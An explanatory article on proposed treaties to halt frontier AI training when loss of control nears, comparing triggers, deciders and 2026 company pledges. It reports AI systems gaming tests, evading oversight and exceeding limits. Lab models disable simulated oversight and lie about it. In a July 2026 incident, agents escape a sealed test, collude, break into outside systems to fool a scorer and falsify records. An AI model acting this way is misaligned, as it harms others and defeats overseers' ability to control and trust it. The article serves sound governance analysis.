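# Conditional AI safety treaties: agreements to halt frontier training when loss of control is judged to be near

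## What a conditional AI treaty is

A conditional AI safety treaty is an agreement in which states promise to halt dangerous AI training if a named authority finds that people are close to losing control of AI systems. Each government would have to stop the dangerous work on its own territory, but only after that finding. No such treaty exists. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed one in TIME in November 2024, and the subject drew far more attention in 2026, when heads of the leading AI companies started asking for a way to slow down together.

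### What would have to stop, and why

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its billions or trillions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developers strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. Frontier training is either kind of training applied to general-purpose models at or beyond the highest capability reached so far, a level that keeps rising. Regulators usually measure a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is only a proxy for capability, but the European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses it to treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

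Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions. Official definitions vary. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a multi-country scientific assessment, also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, point out that the Code's wording therefore covers events that people could still recover from. They plotted twelve published scenarios by severity and by how hard each would be to interrupt, and derived three grades: "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded"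 loss of control (great damage, containable with difficulty) and "strict" loss of control (permanent, up to human extinction). A treaty that halts training when bounded loss of control is near would do so earlier, and probably more often, than one that waits until strict loss of control is near.

The argument for expecting loss of control starts from the fact that developers rarely reward exactly what they want during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems got better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers did not become more accurate. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

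In a weak system a wrong goal is a bug. In a very capable one it could be much worse, according to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, because the same few steps help with many different goals: getting money, winning people's trust, copying the system to other servers so that nobody can switch it off. They also describe a route that involves no plotting at all, where companies, governments and militaries hand decisions to AI systems because human checking is expensive and their competitors have cut back on it. (A halt to training bears mostly on the first route. The second could continue with models already in use.)

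The evidence on loss of control is still partial. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must all hold: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it against human control, and a deployment that gives the system enough access to do harm. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. The report also judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Some of that assessment soon became outdated. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of at least two other companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity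 test. Such a breach shows containment failing on real networks, but it falls short of loss of control as long as people can still shut the agents down.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) said that AI systems still lacked the capabilities loss of control would require, and called the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Some prominent researchers have dismissed the worry altogether. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared it to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", in a line TIME quoted in 2024.

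### Who does the testing

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Britain's has been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the US government's main institution for frontier safety. As of March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues also counted institutes or close equivalents in the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no single official institute, but five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

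The institutes' basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The British and American institutes have run such tests together, for example on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails today may succeed with a different prompt or better tools. The British institute has stated that its evaluations do not certify anything as safe. Bengio and colleagues would therefore require developers to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit.

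### How a treaty comes to bind anyone

Governments first negotiate and sign a text. Signing mostly signals intent, although under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Each state then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, usually after its legislature approves. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve. Most treaties also set a condition for entry into force, the moment at which they become legally binding, so a treaty may bind nobody even after some states have ratified it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, once Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it.

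A conditional treaty has one more stage. After it enters into force, its main duty is a dormant obligation, which is legally in force but requires no action until the trigger. The trigger is the stated condition together with the formal finding that it has been met. Entry into force depends on ratifications and is separate from the trigger, which depends on danger. If the finding came while half the necessary states were still waiting for their parliaments to approve the treaty, there would be no duty for it to activate.

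Some researchers doubt that states can ratify any serious AI treaty in the short to medium term, and prefer to build on voluntary codes and technical standards. Scholefield and colleagues review that position but favor a treaty, because the risks are severe and cross borders.

### Two things people mean by "conditional"

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay, *When AI Builds Itself*, calling for a coordinated way to slow or pause frontier development. Press reports described two different conditions for a pause. The Irish Times (2026) reported a pause if AI systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop too. A Fudan University page also described this second condition, calling the plan a "conditional, collective action".

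Both readings have a basis in the essay, but they are different conditions. The first makes a duty depend on danger, while the second is a promise to stop only if rivals do the same. Anthropic's commitment is of the second kind. The company expects that it would slow or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", in a passage reproduced by the link blog skybrian. OpenAI wants an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", which sounds like a danger condition but leaves open who judges the need. OpenAI recognised this gap in a later policy statement, where it promised to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

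A treaty can make a halt conditional on both danger and the other party's compliance. Suppose the United States and China agree to an article under which each party halts frontier training within fourteen days of a joint finding that loss of control is near, and may resume if inspectors establish that the other party has not halted. The comparison below shows what a state would do under that article and under each condition by itself.

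| Situation | Danger condition alone | Reciprocity condition alone | Both, as in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding of danger, rival still training | Trains | Trains | Trains |
| No finding of danger, rival has stopped | Trains | Halts | Trains |
| Finding of danger, rival has stopped | Halts | Halts | Halts |
| Finding of danger, rival still training | Halts | Trains | Halts, then may resume |

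The second row shows that a purely reciprocal promise does not depend on danger. Taken literally, it is an offer to pause now if others do too. In the bottom row, a state that keeps its word under a danger condition alone stops while its rival carries on. If the treaty has both conditions, each state may end up training just when the authority has judged training to be dangerous. No wording can make this case harmless. States can only try to make it rare through verification, the methods by which they check that others are keeping the agreement.

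### From company promises to a treaty between states

The danger condition comes from the if-then commitments in company policies. In these, a company promises to take a set protective step if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. Transformer credits the concept to the evaluation group METR, the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and the British government, among others. Companies first published such policies in late 2023. By the time of Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had fairly detailed ones, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar.

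In Karnofsky's example, the "if" is a model that could coach a malicious novice well enough to have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is that the company deploys the model only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and stores the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the company can do neither, it should not deploy or even keep such a model, which in practice probably means pausing development before the capability arrives. Because tests are imprecise, he suggested leaving a buffer, so that the "then" starts when the capability looks close. A treaty that halts training when loss of control is *near* includes the same kind of buffer.

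He also saw a political advantage, which the conditional treaty shares. People who expect the capability soon get real precautions, while those who expect it in fifty years or never agree to little more than some testing.

It inherits a difficulty too. Karnofsky allowed that early commitments might need an "escape clause", letting a company drop its promise if a rival that had made none was close to building a more capable model. So the two conditions were already sitting together in one promise in 2024. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, had tried to deal with the rivals more directly: when tests found dangerous capabilities, all frontier developers would pause certain work. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), thought voluntary commitments insufficient and wanted governments to step in. Karnofsky partly agreed. He did not expect voluntary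 promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and thought that regulation, and likely international coordination, would be necessary. (Some companies have since revised their policies after models crossed the old thresholds, according to the Singapore Consensus.)

In May 2024, the Turing Award winners Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao and 22 colleagues published a paper in *Science* asking for policies "that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". The paper took the idea to a much wider audience.

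Strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. Governments should also be ready to respond to worrying capabilities by halting development until adequate protections exist.

The Existential Risk Observatory cites this paper as its starting point, but the two proposals differ in who makes the promise. Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make if-then commitments as a bridge until regulation was complete, and gave national governments the power to halt. Internationally, they asked only that national institutions be able to facilitate agreements and partnerships. The Observatory turned the if-then promise into a duty that states owe one another, first in 2024 and then in the longer paper by Scholefield and colleagues in March 2025.

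Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for that step. Semafor reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind both said that a slower pace would be safer, but that they could not slow down alone. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to a pause. Antitrust law does not prevent states from making such an agreement with each other, and states can also carry out inspections and compel unwilling companies to stop.

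### The parts of such a treaty

Whatever its wording, a conditional treaty has to settle five matters.

- The promise: which training must stop, who must stop it, and what may carry on.
- The trigger: how near is too near. Set it too late and the risk is a missed alarm, where nobody declares the trigger although danger is close. Set it too early and the risk is a false alarm, a costly halt with no danger behind it.
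- The decider: who makes the finding, on what evidence, and whether a government can block it.
- The means of halting: the laws, inspectors and control over computing hardware that let a government stop a training run quickly. States have to build these while the duty is still dormant.
- The exit rules: when a state may withdraw, what the others may do if it cheats, and who can declare that training is safe to resume.

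## What the proposals would have states promise

The Existential Risk Observatory has proposed two versions of its treaty, with quite different obligations for governments. A state that joined the November 2024 version would not have to do anything until someone warned that loss of control was near. Under the March 2025 version, it would have to start supervising its AI companies as soon as the treaty entered into force. The AI companies' own 2026 proposals would mostly require less than either version.

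### The Observatory's two texts

Under the proposal in TIME, signatory countries, which should include at least the United States and China, would agree to "halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once people come too close to losing control of AI.

The Observatory chose a dormant duty partly for political reasons. PauseAI, an activist group, had already proposed a treaty to pause development worldwide. The Observatory noted that many people find this unpalatable, because human-level AI may still be a long way off and AI does a lot of good in the meantime. But it also thought that another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might suddenly put human-level AI within a few months' training time. States can hardly negotiate and ratify a treaty that quickly, so the Observatory wanted the promise in place first.

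The scope of the halt depends on what counts as "potentially unsafe". The AI of 2024 could continue, since the Observatory considered all of it far below the danger level. Narrow systems with a single task, such as climate modelling, could also continue. Developers could keep building general-purpose models if they demonstrated to a regulator that the yearly risk of loss of control stayed below some limit. The Observatory suggested 0.002% as an example.

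That last exemption puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is contested. In their review of the field, Scholefield and colleagues note that Luca Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Today's tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, so a frontier developer probably could not prove a risk as small as 0.002%, and the halt would then cover nearly all frontier training. If regulators had to prove danger instead, a halt might cover only one or two models.

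The duty is also territorial, so a company could move its next training run to a country outside the treaty. The Observatory answered that the signatories would have an interest in checking on each other and in keeping uncontrollable AI from appearing elsewhere. That prediction may be right, but the article contains no duty to inspect anyone.

The Observatory left the decision to trigger a halt to the AI safety institutes, because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private laboratories. It did not define "too close" and conceded that the question would stay difficult.

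The 2025 paper keeps the institutes and the halt but puts a whole regulatory system in front of them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the main duties. Most of them do not wait for any finding of danger:

- States set a compute threshold and regulate the development of every model above it. The institutes choose the number, revise it, and may add other measures.
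- Institutes or other public bodies test each of these models at intervals during its development, with partial or full access to its internals. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and management.
- Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much compute they use.
- States keep track of AI chips through the supply chain and accept inspections.

Only the pause in the 2025 treaty is conditional. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must make sure that its development stops. The treaty's other obligations apply without such a finding, and they make up most of what it requires of a company with a large model.

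Suppose a company starts training a very large model in Virginia. Under the 2024 article, it could continue until the institutes warned that loss of control was near, and then all potentially unsafe training would stop in every signatory state at once. Under the 2025 paper, examiners would look at the company's model from early on. If they found an unacceptable risk, training of that model would stop, while rivals could continue unless their own models also failed. This is more like a regulator refusing a licence than an international emergency. Such pauses would probably happen more often than a general halt, and each would cost much less.

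The 2025 proposal would also allow halts for more reasons. Its list covers loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use, so a model could qualify just by being too useful to criminals. The Observatory's summary describes even the 2024 proposal in these broader terms, although the TIME article mentioned only loss of control. Governments already act on such grounds. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities, and that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Those measures limited access but did not stop training. Under the 2025 text, an institute that shared the officials' worries could have stopped development too, even if nobody claimed that loss of control was near.

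The 2025 wording is unclear about what states must do when an institute cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institutes should be "convinced" that it does not, but states have to pause the model only if the institutes determine that it does. With testing in its present state, inconclusive results could be the usual outcome, so whoever drafts the treaty would have to specify whether they require a pause.

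Several other treaty proposals avoid the problem by setting fixed compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold spread. Some proposals add a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may train models, and Tolga Bilge's draft treaty adds an outright ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Such a ban doesn't require anyone to judge whether danger is near, but it would stop harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. The Observatory's 2025 treaty uses compute only to select the models that need examining, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

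### Stopping before the danger arrives

The sequence of test, alarm and halt is older than the treaty. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked it out for companies in 2023, under the name coordinated pausing, in five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
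3. The other developers get notice of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get developers to pause. Developers might pause voluntarily, under public pressure alone. They might sign an agreement with each other, or all submit to one auditor. Or the law might require both the tests and the pause.

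In step three, one company's failed test also stops work at its competitors. The Observatory's 2025 treaty has no such rule. The rule makes sense if the capability comes from methods that everyone uses, because the competitors are then probably weeks or months from the same result. It also gives companies less reason to hide a failed test, since a company that reports one does not fall behind its competitors. But a failure at the most careless company can halt everyone else's work, and companies might lobby hard for tests that nobody fails.

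Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme, and it remains an obstacle. A commentator in Lawfare argued in March 2026 that uncertainty about it, real or perceived, already discourages laboratories from working together on safety.

Shlomit Wagman applied the same logic to states, with an earlier alarm. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, and has experience getting governments that distrust one another to cooperate. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing will not soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI, but that they share an interest in avoiding catastrophe and should limit their negotiations to that.

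Her pact would rest on early warning signs that both sides accept in advance. Her examples include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself,
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations,
- sharp movement toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities,
- unusual jumps in the use of compute,
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what the systems are doing.

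When signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than the safeguards against it, "specified development steps slow or pause" before the capability arrives. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit for AI.

Under the Observatory's 2024 promise, the institutes have to judge only how near people are to losing control, whereas Wagman's parties have to compare two speeds, of which the speed of safeguards is much harder to measure. Outsiders may notice one of her signs, a jump in compute, from electricity use or chip purchases, but only people inside a company can see another, the share of research that AI does. For that evidence she looks partly to independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, as Dario Amodei had proposed days earlier. She adds that these evaluators cannot settle what Washington and Beijing need to know about each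 other. There she asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and have serious enough consequences, that complying is the better choice.

A warning sign is also weaker evidence than a finding of danger. Compute use can jump because a company has a new product to serve, so acting this early would bring more false alarms. Wagman's "specified" steps matter because states will accept a false alarm more easily if it delays one kind of training for a month than if it shuts down the industry.

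### What the companies asked for in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June essay with the reciprocity condition, argued mainly from the company's own records. By May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In a standard test, engineers ask a model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Humans still mostly chose what to work on. If AI systems took over that too, they could design their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that this might increase the risk of losing control.

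From this Anthropic concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It thought that stopping alone would do little except change which company leads, and that a joint pause would be hard to check because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those are the main questions for any conditional treaty, and the essay answers none of them. Anthropic promises research and meetings, but says only that it "expects" it would pause.

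In July the idea spread to the staff of other companies. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to slow down now. A day after the statement's release, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with Andrew Trask's count from the evening of 28 July, which lists 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab, together about 4% of the three workforces. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios.

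The signatories hold different views on slowing or stopping AI development. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposes stopping. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The word "pace" is broad enough to fit all these views. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could mean anything from models breaking out of test environments to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. Such ambiguity is reasonable in a petition, but in a treaty it would become a problem when someone had to decide whether to stop.

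The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI then asked the laboratories for something more definite. Their September letter, on the New York State Assembly website (2026), called on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, without waiting for the federal government.

About a week later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He considered it urgent because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because in the July breach OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, with greater capabilities and no better aims, could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

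First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous, employee-level access to check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this alone. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted the US government to permit these talks through a narrow antitrust waiver, without joining them. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with attention to verification.

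None of the steps is a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because, he explained, models were then too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He argued that current models are full of those problems, so an extra year or two would now help a lot. His argument about timing helps the case for a duty to halt that starts late, even though he rejects a halt himself.

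Amodei (2026) has since taken a firmer position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, because AI brings great benefits, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, which makes stopping conditional on danger but leaves the company as the only judge. His rejection of a pause fits badly with the June essay, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected to join one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts a good outcome more than he argues for it.

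Part 2 proposes legislation instead, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic has adopted a version for itself, under which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, noted in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period doesn't depend on an authority declaring that danger is close, but it also adds no further restriction when danger is close.

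The other laboratories answered the September essay quickly. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote on 12 September, in a post reproduced by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. He also promised evaluators the same employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. OpenAI has so far done less than Altman pledged. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, which it presented as meeting its obligations under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

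### Whom the proposals would bind

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What sets the duty off | Who decides | What must stop | What applies beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2024 | States, including the US and China | People come too close to loss of control | AI safety institutes | Potentially unsafe training on a state's territory | No stated duty |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | States, including the US and China | A model poses any unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Development of that model | Compute threshold, audits, cloud reporting, chip tracking |
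| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Frontier developers | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers, a shared auditor or the law, depending on the version | Certain work at that developer and related work at others | Testing |
| Wagman, September 2026 | The US and China | Danger approaches faster than safeguards | Indicators that both sides accept in advance | Specified development steps | Enough monitoring to make cheating detectable |
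| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nobody yet | Rivals verifiably slow or stop | Left open | Frontier development, for a time | Research on verification |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody | None stated | None stated | Nothing | Work on tools for pacing |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Anthropic, on evaluators only | No danger trigger | Evaluators check; companies and governments would set limits | Nothing, though progress slows | Evaluators inside companies |
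| Altman's reply, September 2026 | OpenAI, by public pledge | No danger trigger | Evaluators check | Nothing | Evaluators inside OpenAI |

Only the Observatory's two texts and Wagman's pact are proposals for agreements between states, and no government has adopted any of them. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a more detailed agreement, but its restrictions would not depend on an alarm.) Coordinated pausing is a scheme for companies, although a legislature would have to enact its legal version. Anthropic's June essay calls for research and describes what the company expects to do, and the July statement is a request to one government. Amodei's plan combines a voluntary commitment by Anthropic with requests to everybody else. Altman's reply is also a voluntary commitment.

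These differences would have affected the response to the July breach, in which two OpenAI models, one an unreleased research system, tried to get the answers to their own test from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the 2024 treaty, training would have continued unless the institutes judged from the breach that loss of control was near, and they could easily have decided that it was not. Under the 2025 treaty, an institute could have ordered a halt to the research system alone. Coordinated pausing would have stopped part of OpenAI's work, and related work at Anthropic, Google and other developers, until the breach was understood. Wagman's list of signs includes manipulating evaluations, so her brakes might have applied, depending on the level the two governments had agreed. Amodei's on-site evaluators would have reported the breach, but training would have continued.

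OpenAI itself decided how to respond. It deactivated and encrypted the research system and restricted access to it. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. When Nolan reported this at the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had crossed that threshold.

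## Defining the trigger

No instrument can measure how close people are to losing control of AI, so a treaty has to name something its parties can measure and set the level at which they must halt training. The main candidates are training compute, capability test results, the share of AI research done by AI, an estimated yearly risk, and incidents that have already happened. Whether OpenAI's breach of July 2026, one of the best-documented failures of control so far, would have triggered a halt depends on which of these the treaty used.

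### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than it puts on its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, without being told to, got around these limits, exchanged messages, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this.

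The evaluation group METR counted about 700 agents in the six-day attack on Hugging Face, although the first accounts suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to get the answers to their test, which early reports had described as their goal. In about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, an agent had falsified its account of what it was doing. Other agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join.

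OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, about a week after the agents had got into Hugging Face. It then stopped the tests and paused some of its training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet against the rules in late May, but the people who handled a first security alarm in early July did not understand what was happening.

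So people could still stop the agents, and the episode is probably a "deviation", the mildest grade on the scale of Stix and colleagues. But Cotra felt that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is one expert's impression, and another could put it at 5%, so two governments that distrust each other would need a trigger they can both check.

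### Training compute

Compute is the easiest candidate trigger to measure. AI chips come from a few suppliers and run in large data centers that draw a lot of power. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so a compute limit can block the run in advance. Most treaty proposals use compute as a first filter because more compute has tended to bring more capability.

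Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, though, so a fixed limit lets stronger models through each year. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think regulators should revise their thresholds as often as every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Some count only the first long stage of training, while others would add later training and even the compute used to run the finished model. A developer close to the limit would presumably argue for whichever count kept it below. Other measures are no easier to use. A model's parameter count mostly follows compute and is harder to monitor, and nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data.

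A compute trigger would have been of little use in July. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from its commercial line, so any limit that stopped one would probably have stopped both. Part of the danger also arose after training, which a count of training FLOP does not cover. The agents pooled the work and computing power of test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and together they achieved things that no single agent would have.

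### Tested capabilities

A capability trigger takes effect when a model passes certain tests. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Scholefield and colleagues cite, links nine capabilities to loss of control. They include hacking, persuasion, AI research, copying itself to other machines, scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness (knowing what it is and what is happening to it). Tests for these capabilities measure the danger much more directly than compute does, and they can identify a dangerous small model as readily as a large one. They miss anything the testers did not think of, and most of them measure what a model can do but not whether it would do it.

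Test results may be unreliable even with a well-chosen prompt, because models may detect that they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. If an institute finds no dangerous capability, it cannot be sure whether the model lacks one or has detected the test.

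One less familiar problem raised by the July incident is that test results depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI built a new test afterwards to measure how often a model tries to break into the infrastructure around it. With ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the rate could drop more than a hundredfold. The developer would naturally report the low figure and a worried foreign government the high one, and both figures would be accurate, so a treaty has to specify which version of the model counts. For a halt to training, the version without the product safeguards seems the better choice, because developers run that version in their own laboratories and a thief would use it.

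Scores can also mislead by themselves. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how. A score could therefore include successes that no model had earned, and it would not reflect the attack on a real company. Examiners need to read the records of what the models did as well as the scores, and because records were falsified, they also need to check that those records are accurate.

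The events of July would very likely have met a capability trigger based on hacking ability alone, at least once people knew the facts. OpenAI has since written that its next family of models, Astra, may have "cyber-critical" capabilities. But a model can be excellent at hacking and still do what people tell it, so a treaty with that trigger would halt training over a risk of misuse. Requiring all nine capabilities might delay the halt too long. A developer could also contest almost any positive result by calling the test unrealistic.

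### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, capability may rise faster than institutes can test it. A trigger based on the share of this work done by AI would mark the point where warning time runs short, even if no model had misbehaved.

The best-known figure is the one Anthropic published in June, that Claude writes more than 80% of its code. Code is only part of research, however, and a share is an awkward thing to set a limit on. Suppose AI does a fraction *p* of the work in practically no time, while people do the rest at their old pace. The work then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast:

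- at 80%, 5 times as fast,
- at 95%, 20 times,
- at 99%, 100 times.

Real research would not speed up this neatly, since experiments need computing time that better software cannot eliminate. Still, most of the acceleration comes in the last few percent, where honest people would find it hardest to agree. If one auditor puts the share at 95% and another at 99%, their estimates of the speedup differ by a factor of five.

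They could disagree about many cases, such as when a model writes a line of code that an engineer then rewrites, or proposes twenty experiments from which a researcher picks one. The company decides how to record such cases, and only its own staff or on-site evaluators can see the logs. It would be more informative to measure the acceleration directly, by giving similar projects to teams with and without AI help and comparing their times. But a company would have to set up that comparison deliberately, and it could choose projects that gave the result it wanted.

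The trigger would have missed the July attack or, at best, been met at the same time. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their attack did not require AI to do research. The trigger could also be met without a loss of control, because a careful laboratory could automate nearly everything and still keep control of its models. Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm depends on both automation and loss of control.

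### A limit on yearly risk

All of these measures stand in for a risk, so a treaty could instead limit the risk itself. An article in TIME suggested a limit of 0.002% a year, calling it "the safety threshold we accept for nuclear reactors". Four months later, Scholefield and colleagues cited an American goal of less than 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year for damage to a reactor's core, a limit five times as high.

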